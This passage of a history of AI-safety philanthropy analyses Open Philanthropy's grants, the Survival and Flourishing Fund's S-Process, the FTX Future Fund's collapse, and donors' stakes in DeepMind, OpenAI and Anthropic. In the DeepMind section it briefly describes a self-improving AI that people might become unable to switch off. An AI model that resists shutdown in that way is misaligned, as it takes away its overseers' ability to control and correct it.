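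*Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, an analysis of 107 awards in the database, found that the annual total rose by about $9 million a year in 2020 dollars. Growth was very uneven, and a linear trend explained only 40 per cent of the variation between years. Typical grant size showed no clear trend. Muehlhauser attributed the large fluctuations in policy spending to the staff time and opportunities available. As in 2011, when the Singularity Institute had no immediate plans for using more money, spending was limited partly by a shortage of people and projects.

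### Whether one funder set the agenda

Open Philanthropy was large enough to shape the field without telling anyone what to think. It aimed to cover half of MIRI's budget, launched the best-known academic centre and the largest policy centre, and paid for students who might later work at either centre. A young researcher looking for a salary could see in its grants database which questions attracted money. If Open Philanthropy was wrong about the risks, many people would share its mistake, and few of them would have a financial reason to point it out.

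Berger and Oehlsen reply that disagreement among grantees was deliberate. They write that Open Philanthropy was so unsure what would help that it gave recipients considerable freedom, and ended up funding many who disagreed about both the dangers and the remedies. They mention two papers that *Politico* discussed in 2024, both from groups that Open Philanthropy had funded. One found that language models could help people with little laboratory training to develop new pathogens. The other, from the think tank RAND, found that current models did not substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. Open Philanthropy also held an essay contest to test its views on AI risk, and gave the top prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a paper that strongly challenged them. Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* adds that the organisation has no institutional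 view on AI, and that its staff and grantees often disagree.

These examples show that people could take the money and reach unwelcome conclusions, but they are weaker evidence about who chose the questions. Both *Politico* papers are about whether AI could help someone cause a biological catastrophe, the kind of question Open Philanthropy wanted answered. In 2016 Karnofsky had said the programme was less likely to focus on job losses and inequality, because he expected them to develop gradually, do less extreme damage and attract more attention from others. A researcher who thought these were the main dangers of AI could still look for money elsewhere, but had little reason to expect it from this programme.

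The MIRI grants are arguably a better example of tolerance than the ones Berger and Oehlsen chose. Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted MIRI's methods, but the foundation funded them for years, partly because they were so different from everyone else's. It also described MIRI as particularly well aligned with its values, so it was more tolerant of differences in method than of differences in purpose.

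After supporting the Center for AI Safety in 2023, Open Philanthropy made it a final "exit grant" of $1,866,559. This gave the centre, which had organised the most widely reported statement in the field's history, enough to operate for about a year while it looked for other funding.

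## Grants chosen by panels and regrantors

Karnofsky and Tuna had to approve every grant at Open Philanthropy. From 2019 Tallinn tried a form of *regranting*, in which he supplied the money but asked other people to choose the recipients. Regranting lets a donor draw on other people's knowledge, and it gives applicants more than one judge to persuade. But the judges may all know the same people, and the funding still ends when the donor stops giving.

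### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses

The Survival and Flourishing Fund started with about $2 million that Tallinn had donated to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university researchers. The fund calls itself a "virtual fund" because it organises applications and reviews to help donors decide where to give. The round totals in *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* add up to about $19 million for 2021, $18 million for 2022 and $42 million for 2023. Some of this money went to work unrelated to AI, including $979,000 in late 2021 for a group that studies how to feed people after a global disaster.

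Tallinn, the mathematician Andrew Critch, the programmer Oliver Habryka and two others developed the selection method, which they call the S-Process, with S for "simulation". The fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations* and its round announcements describe the main steps:

1. The funders choose between four and twelve *recommenders*, who read the applications and declare any conflicts of interest.
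2. For each applicant, each recommender enters the value of the first dollar, the point at which another dollar would be useless, and how the value falls in between. The result is a curve showing what each further dollar is worth.
3. The recommenders meet, vote on which applicants to discuss, and revise their curves.
4. The funders draw similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much they value letting each one direct another dollar.
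5. A program hands out the money $1,000 at a time. Each recommender's turn goes to whichever applicant now ranks highest on that person's curves, given what every applicant has already received.
6. The funders look at the result and decide what to pay.

An invented example shows how this differs from taking an average. Ana and Ben each have $30,000 to divide between a laboratory and a summer school, in steps of $10,000. Ana values the laboratory's first $10,000 at 10 points and each further step at one point less than the last. She sees no value in the summer school. Ben values the laboratory's first $10,000 at 6 points, dropping by one with each step, and the summer school's first $10,000 at 8 points, dropping by two.

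| Turn | Laboratory's next $10,000 | Summer school's next $10,000 | Money goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 0 | Laboratory |
| Ben | 5 | 8 | Summer school |
| Ana | 9 | 0 | Laboratory |
| Ben | 4 | 6 | Summer school |
| Ana | 8 | 0 | Laboratory |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | Summer school |

Each applicant gets $30,000. If Ana and Ben had averaged their scores, the laboratory would have started at 8 and the summer school at 4, with each score falling by one point per step. The laboratory would have received $50,000 and the summer school $10,000. The funders can also change the outcome by trusting one recommender more. If they let Ana direct $40,000, she would give it all to the laboratory, and Ben would give the remaining $20,000 to the summer school.

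The method deliberately favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about, as the fund explains in its *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). Open Philanthropy had reasoned similarly about MIRI in 2017. The weakness is that strong opposition counts for no more than indifference. Even if Ana believed that the summer school would do serious harm, Ben could still fund it unless she persuaded him not to.

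Recommenders in the late-2021 round could originally keep a grant off the public list, but they couldn't stop the payment. All six agreed to give up this power, partly because anyone who didn't use it on a grant would seem to endorse that grant. In the second round of 2023, recommenders could publicly disown a grant, but none did.

The curves also reward large requests. Suppose a charity's first dollar is worth 10 points and the value falls steadily to zero at $100,000. Once the charity has $50,000, the next dollar is worth 5. If it persuades a recommender that it could use $200,000, that same dollar is worth 7.5, although the charity's work hasn't changed. Recommenders can bend the curve to correct for this, but one who took part in 2021 thought the panel had not done so nearly enough.

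According to that recommender, the panel had plenty of money and too little time. None of the six would have spent the whole $9.6 million alone, because they could not find enough projects they considered worthwhile. They distributed it by combining their lists, so an applicant often had to convince only one person that a grant was better than keeping the money. Recommenders investigated some six- and seven-figure grants very little. They relied on their existing opinions of an organisation or the opinions of people they trusted, which helped applicants with connections to effective altruism. Most of the money went to organisations that openly identified with the movement.

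Conflicts of interest were hard to avoid in such a small field. Habryka, who had helped to design the process, was one of the six recommenders, and Lightcone Infrastructure, which he runs, received $880,000 in the round. Recommenders could not fund an organisation if they had a conflict of interest with it, and could join the discussion of it only to answer questions. These rules give some protection, but it is limited when the other recommenders are colleagues and any of them can supply the money.

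Tallinn provided about 92 per cent of the money in that round, and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb and a family foundation supplied the rest. Tallinn delegated most of the work of choosing grants to the panel but kept the right to overrule it. In late 2023 the process recommended $223,000 for the research group of Max Tegmark, Tallinn's co-founder at the Future of Life Institute. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) disclosed that Tallinn had already given the group $1 million on his own initiative.

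### Small grants and shared donors

The Survival and Flourishing Fund pays only charities and projects hosted by charities. A programmer who wanted six months off work to learn AI safety research had to look elsewhere, and often applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, one of a group of four funds run by effective altruists. It has made grants since 2017 and supports work on AI, pandemics and other long-term dangers. By 2023 it had given away $20 million, about half of it for AI safety.

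Its median AI safety grant was about $25,000, compared with $100,000 at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $257,000 at Open Philanthropy. At that size, a funder can try out ten newcomers for the price of one typical Open Philanthropy grant. Many of them will not become researchers, but each unsuccessful grant costs little, and people without an institution have few other sources of funding. However, even a small request takes up a grantmaker's time.

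The Long-Term Future Fund made its own decisions, but much of its money came from the donors who dominated the rest of the field. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40 per cent of its funding in 2022 and another $3.1 million in 2023. In late 2021 Tallinn gave it $1,417,000, the largest grant in that Survival and Flourishing Fund round. In 2023 it received $564,000 of his money recommended through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $197,659 through Lightspeed Grants, a faster programme that he also financed. These two sums and Open Philanthropy's $3.1 million total about $3.9 million, equal to 58 per cent of the $6.67 million that the Long-Term Future Fund gave away that year.

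A researcher could apply to four funders and find Moskovitz and Tuna or Tallinn behind much of the money at all of them. The extra funds did bring in more people to judge proposals, which had some value in a field with so few experts. An idea that did not interest Open Philanthropy's staff might still appeal to a Long-Term Future Fund manager. But the judges overlapped too, since the Long-Term Future Fund's chair, Asya Bergal, also worked at Open Philanthropy. In 2023 she prepared to step down as the two organisations tried to become more independent. Open Philanthropy also stopped giving the fund money outright and instead offered to match other people's donations, up to $3.5 million.

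Any total of the field's income has to allow for regranting, because the same dollar can appear first as a grant to the Long-Term Future Fund and then as a grant from it. In the late-2021 round, 22 per cent of the money went to the Long-Term Future Fund and a sister fund, which would both regrant it.

### The FTX Future Fund

In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, emerged as a donor who seemed likely to end this dependence on two fortunes. He was the main funder of the FTX Future Fund, which aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects. FTX had also bought a stake in Anthropic. Nick Beckstead left Open Philanthropy to run the fund with Leopold Aschenbrenner, the philosopher William MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan. They had far more money than four people could easily give away, and wanted to find out which grantmaking methods worked on a large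 scale.

The Future Fund experimented with giving grant budgets to individuals. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* announced a first group of 21 part-time grantmakers, called regrantors, most with between $250,000 and a few million dollars to allocate. By early April there were more than 100 regrantors, some with as little as $100,000, and the fund had set aside over $100 million for the experiment.

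Regrantors found projects, talked to the recipients and sent in their recommendations. The fund's staff checked these mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and compliance with charity law, and usually replied within 72 hours. They discouraged grants to organisations that effective altruists already supported. The fund argued that large donors don't always hear about the best opportunities, but someone working in the right laboratory or city might.

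The rules also encouraged haste. Regrantors had about six months to use their budgets, and the fund paid them partly according to how much they gave away. The fund did not publish their names. This protected them from flattery and a flood of requests, but outsiders could not find out whom to ask, while a regrantor's friends might already know. The fund also invited anyone to apply directly, but gave them only three weeks. More than 1,700 did, and about 4 per cent succeeded.

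By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

| Who found the project | All grants | Amount | AI grants | Amount for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | 15 | $5 million |
| The fund's own staff | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million |

Regrantors directed roughly half of the fund's AI spending, compared with less than a quarter of its total spending. The programme was meant to spread decisions widely, but most of its money went to a few large grants. Across all subjects, the 11 largest of its 168 grants accounted for $23 million, while the 110 grants below $50,000 totalled only about $2 million.

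The team thought the open call had gone somewhat worse than expected and that regranting should probably continue. It formed these opinions after a few months, before most of the projects could have produced anything. The fund planned a more systematic review in October.

### Bankruptcy and its effects on grantees

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, after customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and it could not pay them. The fund's team had resigned the day before. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022), in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, told grantees that the fund probably could not honour many of its commitments. The fund had committed about $160 million by then.

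The fund's AI safety grants came to about $20 million by June and $32 million by the start of August. The higher estimate leaves out later grants because many recipients had to return donations they had received after 11 August, three months before the bankruptcy filing. In a US bankruptcy, those managing the failed company can try to recover certain earlier payments for its creditors. Gifts are especially vulnerable because the company got nothing of value in return. Grantees therefore risked never receiving money they had been promised and having to repay money they had already spent.

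The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, could afford to give up the $1.25 million it had received from FTX because it had not spent most of it and had other supporters willing to make up the difference. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), it wrote that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors and that it intended to return the full amount. A doctoral student at Cambridge without such support dropped out when his FTX funding fell through, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding*. Regranting was designed to reach people without institutions or other donors, so its recipients were often the least able to cope with losing it.

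Emergency help came quickly, mostly from people already in the field. Two days after the bankruptcy filing, Nonlinear, a small effective altruist organisation, offered grants of under $10,000 to people who had been relying on the fund. On 16 November Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply. But it was also pausing most new grants for long-term causes while it reconsidered its plans, except for urgent cases and existing commitments.

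Tallinn doubled the budgets for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *speculation grants*, which about 20 volunteers could approve without waiting for a full round, though individuals still could not apply. The volunteers had started with about $4 million between them, according to the fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*, and their budgets rose or fell depending on how a later panel valued their choices. One commenter on *SFF is doubling speculation rapid grant budgets* understood the increase as an advance on the next main round, which would not itself grow. If so, the increase helped organisations through the winter but did not replace the funding the field had lost.

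The Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds totaled $24 million more in 2023 than in 2022, but this increase covered all its subjects. By comparison, the Future Fund had put an estimated $32 million into AI safety alone in about five months. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 total included $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, which also accepted individuals and backed some projects far from ordinary research, such as litigation over AI safety ($404,200) and a campaign to halt AI development ($88,900). The Future of Life Institute contributed about $1.5 million to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's second round that year. Manifund revived the Future Fund's regranting model with about $2 million, but took applications openly through its website.

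These efforts did not keep up with demand for funding. Lightspeed received around 600 applications, and by the summer people in the field were hearing that it had many more promising ones than it could fund. In September the Long-Term Future Fund expected to be $450,000 short each month for the next six months. Open Philanthropy had money, but only one of its grantmakers worked mainly on technical AI safety. Less than two years earlier, in late 2021, the recommenders had struggled to find enough good uses for $9.6 million.

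Moskovitz has since started giving through Tallinn's panel as well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists both men as sources for many of the grants in its main 2026 round, which totalled $63.64 million.

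## The same donors as backers of AI companies

In 2022 FTX paid roughly $500 million for its stake in Anthropic, more than fifteen times the Future Fund's estimated spending on AI safety. Other donors had also backed both research and companies, on a smaller scale. Thiel and Tallinn invested in DeepMind. Musk and Open Philanthropy gave money to OpenAI, and Tallinn and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic.

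Most of these donors thought that someone would build advanced AI anyway, and that it would go better if the builders worried about safety. Their critics argue that the money started or intensified a race to build the technology that the research was supposed to make safe. If the critics are right, backing these companies could count for more in judging the donors than all their research grants.

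### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

DeepMind's founders wanted to build AGI when most investors thought the idea absurd. Two of them, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit, and Yudkowsky helped introduce them to Thiel. The journalist Cade Metz reports in *Genius Makers* that Thiel supplied £1.4 million of the company's first £2 million. That was about $2.2 million, more than the $1,627,000 that Thiel's foundation gave the institute in total.

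An institute that warned about superhuman AI helped DeepMind, which wanted to build it, find its first big investor, Peter Thiel. Thiel probably saw no conflict, because he wanted technology to make dramatic leaps and DeepMind was attempting one.

Tallinn had more reason to hesitate. *Jaan Tallinn*, a profile by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, describes him as a former investor in and director of DeepMind. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, writes that this investment first made him afraid of superhuman AI. The fear probably came first, because Tallinn had read Yudkowsky's essays in 2009, before DeepMind existed. In Tallinn and Labenz's *Jaan Tallinn Fireside Chat* (2018), a conversation at an effective altruism conference, he said the essays had persuaded him through the idea of *recursive self-improvement*. An AI that can improve its own design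 becomes better at making the next improvement, and people may soon be unable to switch it off. So he invested in DeepMind when he already thought its goal could kill everyone, and he has explained such investments as a way to argue for caution from the inside.

Musk also bought shares in DeepMind. He told CNBC in 2014 that he wanted to keep an eye on AI and was not looking for a return.

These men had been shareholders for less than four years when Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, ending whatever influence their shares gave them. The founders got Google to agree to an ethics board, but Google never published its membership. The early investors made money, and one of the world's richest companies now owned the leading group working on AGI.

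### Musk's billion-dollar pledge to OpenAI

Emails disclosed in Musk's later lawsuit show how OpenAI began. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first.

OpenAI launched as a non-profit that December. Its backers, including Musk, Altman and Thiel, announced commitments of $1 billion. Musk had pressed for that figure and offered to cover whatever the others did not. He gave $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). That is less than 4 per cent of the announced total, but nearly four times what he pledged for the Future of Life Institute's grants. OpenAI has said it raised more than $90 million from other donors.

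By 2017 Musk and OpenAI's other leaders agreed that a non-profit could not raise enough money to keep up with Google. But they could not agree on who should control a for-profit company, and Musk left the board in February 2018. That December he warned them by email that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that they needed billions a year immediately.

These emails complicate the view of OpenAI as a safety project. Its founders were worried about safety, but their solution was to reach AGI before Google, which could work only if OpenAI kept pace.

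### Open Philanthropy buys a board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, sixty times its first grant to MIRI. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, but Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) records that the foundation instead proposed giving $10 million a year for three years towards OpenAI's general work. Under the proposal, Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other director.

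Open Philanthropy said the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on what the money would pay for. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, as Karnofsky thought possible, the organisations at the front of the field would probably have far more influence than groups that only studied the risks. Its technical advisers thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the two leading organisations. A seat at one of them would let Karnofsky encourage work on *alignment*, making AI pursue the goals that people intend, and would help Open Philanthropy learn how the field worked. It might also make safety a respectable career for leading researchers.

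Open Philanthropy had doubts about OpenAI's strategy. At its launch, OpenAI had stressed spreading AI as widely as possible, which Open Philanthropy thought might prove dangerous if some discoveries needed to stay secret. It found OpenAI's more recent statements reassuring but expected further disagreements.

The grant page also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The foundation relied largely on its technical advisers to judge which laboratories mattered most, and two of them worked for the applicant, so disclosing these ties did not make their advice independent.

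Most of OpenAI's work at the time was advancing the state of the art, so a good part of the $30 million presumably went to making AI more capable. Open Philanthropy still listed the grant under risks from advanced AI. It was more than five times the size of the grant in the same category that launched Russell's centre at Berkeley.

### What the board seat did

Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board until 2021. During that time the company created a for-profit arm, took $1 billion from Microsoft and trained GPT-3, the language model that made OpenAI's commercial prospects obvious. Little is publicly known about what he did on the board. Defenders of the grant say that he made room for discussion of safety and governance, and that one director's effect is hard to show. They also reject the charge that Open Philanthropy helped create OpenAI, which is fair, since the grant came more than a year after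 the launch.

On its grant page, Open Philanthropy had asked in advance whether the partnership would produce "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". No one has pointed to a clear example of such a difference from Karnofsky's term.

Karnofsky, whose personal ties had helped to produce the partnership, left the board because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had co-founded Anthropic, a direct competitor. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst who worked at the Georgetown centre, joined the board later that year. It is unclear whether Karnofsky helped to choose her, and the foundation had no formal claim to her seat.

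Toner has said that the board learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 release from Twitter. If directors were not told beforehand about such an important product, the seat gave little influence over what the company released.

A year later Toner and three other directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and Toner left the board. The directors who dismissed Altman had a majority and full legal authority, but they still lost because the staff and Microsoft's money could go elsewhere. One more sympathetic director would probably not have changed that, though critics of the grant sometimes treat the loss of the seat as the real mistake.

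### How Musk's lawsuit ended

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business that made them rich. After three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the jury rejected his claims on 18 May 2026 (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jurors decided only that he had sued too late. He had three years to bring his main claim, and they found that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021 (Ars Technica, *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees*, 2026). The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the case. The Free Press Journal reported that Musk would appeal.

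So nobody has ruled on whether OpenAI broke its promises to its donors. The case shows how little power donors have after they give. Musk had no shares to vote or sell, and after 2018 he had no seat on the board. He could only ask a court to enforce the charity's purpose, and he missed the deadline for doing so.

### Anthropic's first investors

Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021 with five others, most of whom had worked with them at OpenAI. Two of the seven founders, including Christopher Olah, had advised Open Philanthropy on its AI grants. Amodei approached Tallinn for money early that year, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). Tallinn led the company's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May, and Moskovitz also invested. Neither man has disclosed how much he put in.

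This was a change for Tallinn. In 2018 he had said that he backed "almost entirely nonprofits", because an organisation that tries both to do good and to make a profit must trade one against the other. He was especially doubtful about companies that promised to do basic research on AGI and then turn the results into a commercial advantage, which he said almost never worked. Anthropic's plan was close to that. In April 2023 he told Semafor that he was glad a laboratory focused on safety existed, but he also called it "proliferation".

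Moskovitz has been equally uneasy. A New York Times article excerpted in Matrice Jacobine's *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026) describes him as an early donor to OpenAI who fell out with its leaders as it became more of a business. He then helped get Anthropic started and became a non-voting board observer. He told the newspaper that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that all frontier AI companies, including Anthropic, should slow down.

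FTX supplied $500 million of Anthropic's $580 million round in April 2022, and about 71 per cent of the $704 million the company raised in its first two rounds. Bankman-Fried's motives are harder to judge than Tallinn's or Moskovitz's, since he gave to AI safety but also ran a trading business that made many kinds of speculative investment. His shares carried no votes, and any influence over safety that the investment was meant to bring ended with the bankruptcy. Those managing the bankruptcy sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to repay FTX's creditors, and the largest buyer in the first sale was an Abu Dhabi state investor.

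### Did the donors speed up the danger?

Critics argue that these donors accelerated AI development in three ways. Money pays for researchers and computers, and it matters most when a company is young. Backing from well-known people who worry about AI gives a laboratory moral standing, which helps it recruit talented people who would otherwise stay away. Finally, each new company adds competition, which leaves companies less time for caution.

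The history of the three companies supports the last part quite well. Musk helped found OpenAI because he did not trust Google with DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they were unhappy with how it was developing AI. In both cases, people who feared that a careless company would win the race started another competitor. ChatGPT then set off a commercial rush, in which Google hurried to release a rival.

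Altman has made the charge himself. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, because he had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funded and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing a severe critic, so his ranking deserves little weight, but he was in a position to know about OpenAI. If he is right, even the writing that donors funded as a warning about AGI helped attract interest in building it.

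Defenders reply that the donors played a small part, and that faster chips, more data and the success of deep learning would have drawn Google and others into the field whatever Thiel did in 2010. Later investors also put in far more money than the donors. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Anthropic expected to net about $117 billion from its flotation and a concurrent private share sale, more than 900 times what it raised in the round that Tallinn led. The company has roughly $900 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

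Early money can matter however large the later sums were, because a company cannot reach its last funding round without a first. How much it mattered depends on how easily the company could have found the money elsewhere. DeepMind raised money when hardly anyone would fund work on AGI, so Thiel's investment probably mattered a great deal. OpenAI had several rich founders and would very likely have started without Open Philanthropy. By 2021 GPT-3 had shown investors what Amodei's team could do, so Anthropic's funding that year was less decisive. FTX's investment in Anthropic was unusually large for the time, but Google had invested about $300 million by early 2023, so Anthropic might have found other money within a year.

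Defenders of the donors cannot argue that Anthropic would have existed anyway and also count its existence as the donors' achievement. Suppose there was an 80 per cent chance that the company would have raised its first $124 million from ordinary investors. On average, the donors would then be responsible for only a fifth of any acceleration that followed from its existence, and they could claim only a fifth of the credit for its safety research.

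The remaining possibility is that the donors gained influence by taking the place of investors who cared only about returns. Such investors might have pressed Anthropic to release its models faster, or objected to giving outsiders control of its board. This is plausible but very hard to check, because nobody applied that pressure. The evidence that can be checked is less encouraging, since Google bought out DeepMind's shareholders, OpenAI's directors failed to remove its chief executive, and Anthropic has not slowed down, although Moskovitz asked it to.

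The record supports the critics better on influence than on speed. The donors got much less control than they hoped for in all three companies. Nobody knows how much sooner advanced AI arrived because of them, though their backing of DeepMind probably had some effect.

### The Anthropic stakes after the flotation

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. According to *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the seven founders' shares were worth about $142 billion the next day, and Amazon's and Google's about $316 billion. Moskovitz and Tuna's stake was worth billions. The value of Tallinn's stake is not public. According to a Forbes.kz headline, Anthropic made him a billionaire, but Kahn cites an estimate that his fortune was already $900 million in 2019.

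None of these early backers can steer the company through their shares. The founders, through a company they own, hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote, as Zinner explains. Shareholders elect three of the seven directors through that vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four, and its trustees choose their own successors.

The donors' circle was more involved in Anthropic's trust than in its shareholder votes. Anthropic announced the first five trustees in 2023. They included Christiano and Jason Matheny, the first director of the Georgetown centre, both of whom have since left the trust. Research grants had helped make such people prominent and trusted, which may have brought the donors' concerns more attention at Anthropic than their shares did.

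| Company | Backer | Money | Role or rights | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Thiel | £1.4 million invested | Shareholder | Google bought the company in 2014 |
| DeepMind | Tallinn | Undisclosed investment | Director | Google bought the company in 2014 |
| OpenAI | Musk | $38 million given | Co-chair until 2018 | No shares; lost his lawsuit in 2026 |
| OpenAI | Open Philanthropy | $30 million given | Board seat | No shares; Karnofsky left in 2021 |
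| Anthropic | Tallinn | Led a $124 million round | Shareholder | Value of stake not public |
| Anthropic | Moskovitz and Tuna | Undisclosed investment | Board observer | Stake worth billions, held by a non-profit |
| Anthropic | FTX | About $500 million invested | No votes | Sold in 2024 for about $1.3 billion |

### Gifts and investments in one account

A donor can't recover a gift to a research charity, but in the US it normally reduces the donor's tax bill. An investor gets no deduction but keeps an asset, and owes tax on any gain only when selling it. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI earned nothing, although OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in the world. Moskovitz's household, whose fortune funded that grant, also invested in Anthropic out of the same worry, and that investment grew to billions of dollars.

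Some payments fall between donation and investment. Tallinn's investment company owned just under 9 per cent of Faculty, a London business that builds AI systems for companies and governments. Kahn reports that Tallinn also gave Faculty cryptocurrency in 2018 and 2020, worth about $750,000 at the time, for research on making AI fair, private, robust and easier to understand. This research was mostly adjacent to AI risk. If he had sold the cryptocurrency first, he would have owed capital gains tax and had less to give. Because this was a donation to a profit-making company, it would not appear in a list of charitable grants or a list of his investments.

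In early 2025, Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares to a non-profit so that they would not profit personally from a sale. A charity also generally pays little or no tax on such a gain. The shares could eventually pay for far more AI-risk research than the couple had funded before. But if they do, the budget of the largest funder of research on the dangers of AI will rise and fall with the success of a company building it, and a researcher who wants to argue that Anthropic should stop may have to ask for funding that came from its shares.

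The pledge by Anthropic's founders to give away 80 per cent of their shares raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values the pledge at $112 billion. It is not legally binding, and AI safety is only one of the causes it could support, but even 1 per cent of it would be more than $1 billion.

The donors who paid for warnings about AI were also among the first to pay for building it, so a list of their grants alone would wrongly make them look like outsiders to the industry. The public cannot yet compile a full account because Tallinn has not published the size of his stake, and Moskovitz's spokesman declined to name the non-profit that holds the couple's shares.

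## How much private money there was

Nobody kept accounts for AI-risk research as a whole. Donors published lists of grants and charities filed tax returns, but companies disclosed almost nothing about what they spent on safety. The most useful yearly figures come from two blog posts. Sebastian Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates what the field spent from 2014 to 2017. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which he updated in January 2025, uses grant databases to cover later years, including 2023. The two posts measure different things, so their figures do not form a single series.

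### What Farquhar counted

Farquhar put AI safety spending at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and forecast $10.5 million for 2017. In 2014 MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute did almost all the work. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some programme on AI safety, many of them university groups with a single grant from the Future of Life Institute.

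He included only people explicitly trying to reduce "existential risk from machine superintelligence", which is close to the narrow sense of AI-risk research. He excluded computer scientists who worked on verification or transparency for other reasons, and anyone working on near-term AI policy. When an organisation covered several subjects, he estimated what share of its projects concerned AI.

Farquhar tried to count money when people spent it, not when a donor announced it. MIRI, for example, received $1.24 million in contributions in 2014, but he entered only $950,000 for it.

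Company spending was harder to estimate. Farquhar asked some of the companies' researchers, and people outside the companies, how much time went into safety work. He then counted each full-time researcher as $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. This gave about $1.6 million for DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI in 2016, equivalent to five or six full-time researchers. DeepMind accounted for $1 million of that, which looks too high at his own rate, since most of its three or four safety researchers had joined only at the end of the year.

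Several researchers at companies had come from non-profits that paid much less. Farquhar warned that one such move could raise a person's measured cost roughly tenfold, regardless of how it affected the value of their work. Some of the growth he recorded therefore came from higher salaries for the same people.

### A worked example: the 2015 competition

The Future of Life Institute announced its 37 awards in July 2015, but universities take months to process a grant. Farquhar assumed that the winners spent nothing in 2015, 37 per cent of the money in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and the remaining 32 per cent later. He listed the $1.5 million Oxford-Cambridge centre separately, under the Future of Humanity Institute, to avoid counting it twice. The sums below use $7 million as a round figure for the whole competition.

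| | Whole competition | Without the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $7.00m | $5.50m |
| Spent in 2015 (0%) | $0 | $0 |
| Spent in 2016 (37%) | $2.59m | $2.04m |
| Spent in 2017 (31%) | $2.17m | $1.71m |
| Spent later (32%) | $2.24m | $1.76m |
| Share of the field's $6.56m in 2016 | 39% | 31% |

The competition accounts for 39 per cent of 2016 spending if the centre is counted as part of it, and 31 per cent if only the separate research projects are counted. Farquhar's total for that year includes $500,000 for the centre, so the lower figure understates how much of the field Musk and Open Philanthropy were paying for through the competition.

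The date on which money is counted affects the annual totals even more. If Farquhar had counted the competition on the day of the awards, the total would have been about $10 million for 2015 and about $4 million for 2016. The field would have appeared to shrink by 60 per cent in 2016, although it was hiring that year.

The 2017 forecast is the weakest of the four figures, and Farquhar called it "a very loose guess". It left out the Future of Life Institute's second competition and a new centre that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was planning. It included a guess of $1 million for the Center for Applied Rationality, a charity that teaches reasoning skills. That $1 million may explain much of the difference between the forecast and the figure of about $9 million that McAleese quotes for it.

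Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, made the month after Farquhar published, created a bigger problem for estimating the total. Farquhar's 2017 estimate included $450,000 for OpenAI's safety researchers. Counting the grant in full would raise that year's total to about $40 million, but Farquhar's rules would have excluded most of it because most of OpenAI's staff were not working on safety.

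### Grant databases up to 2023

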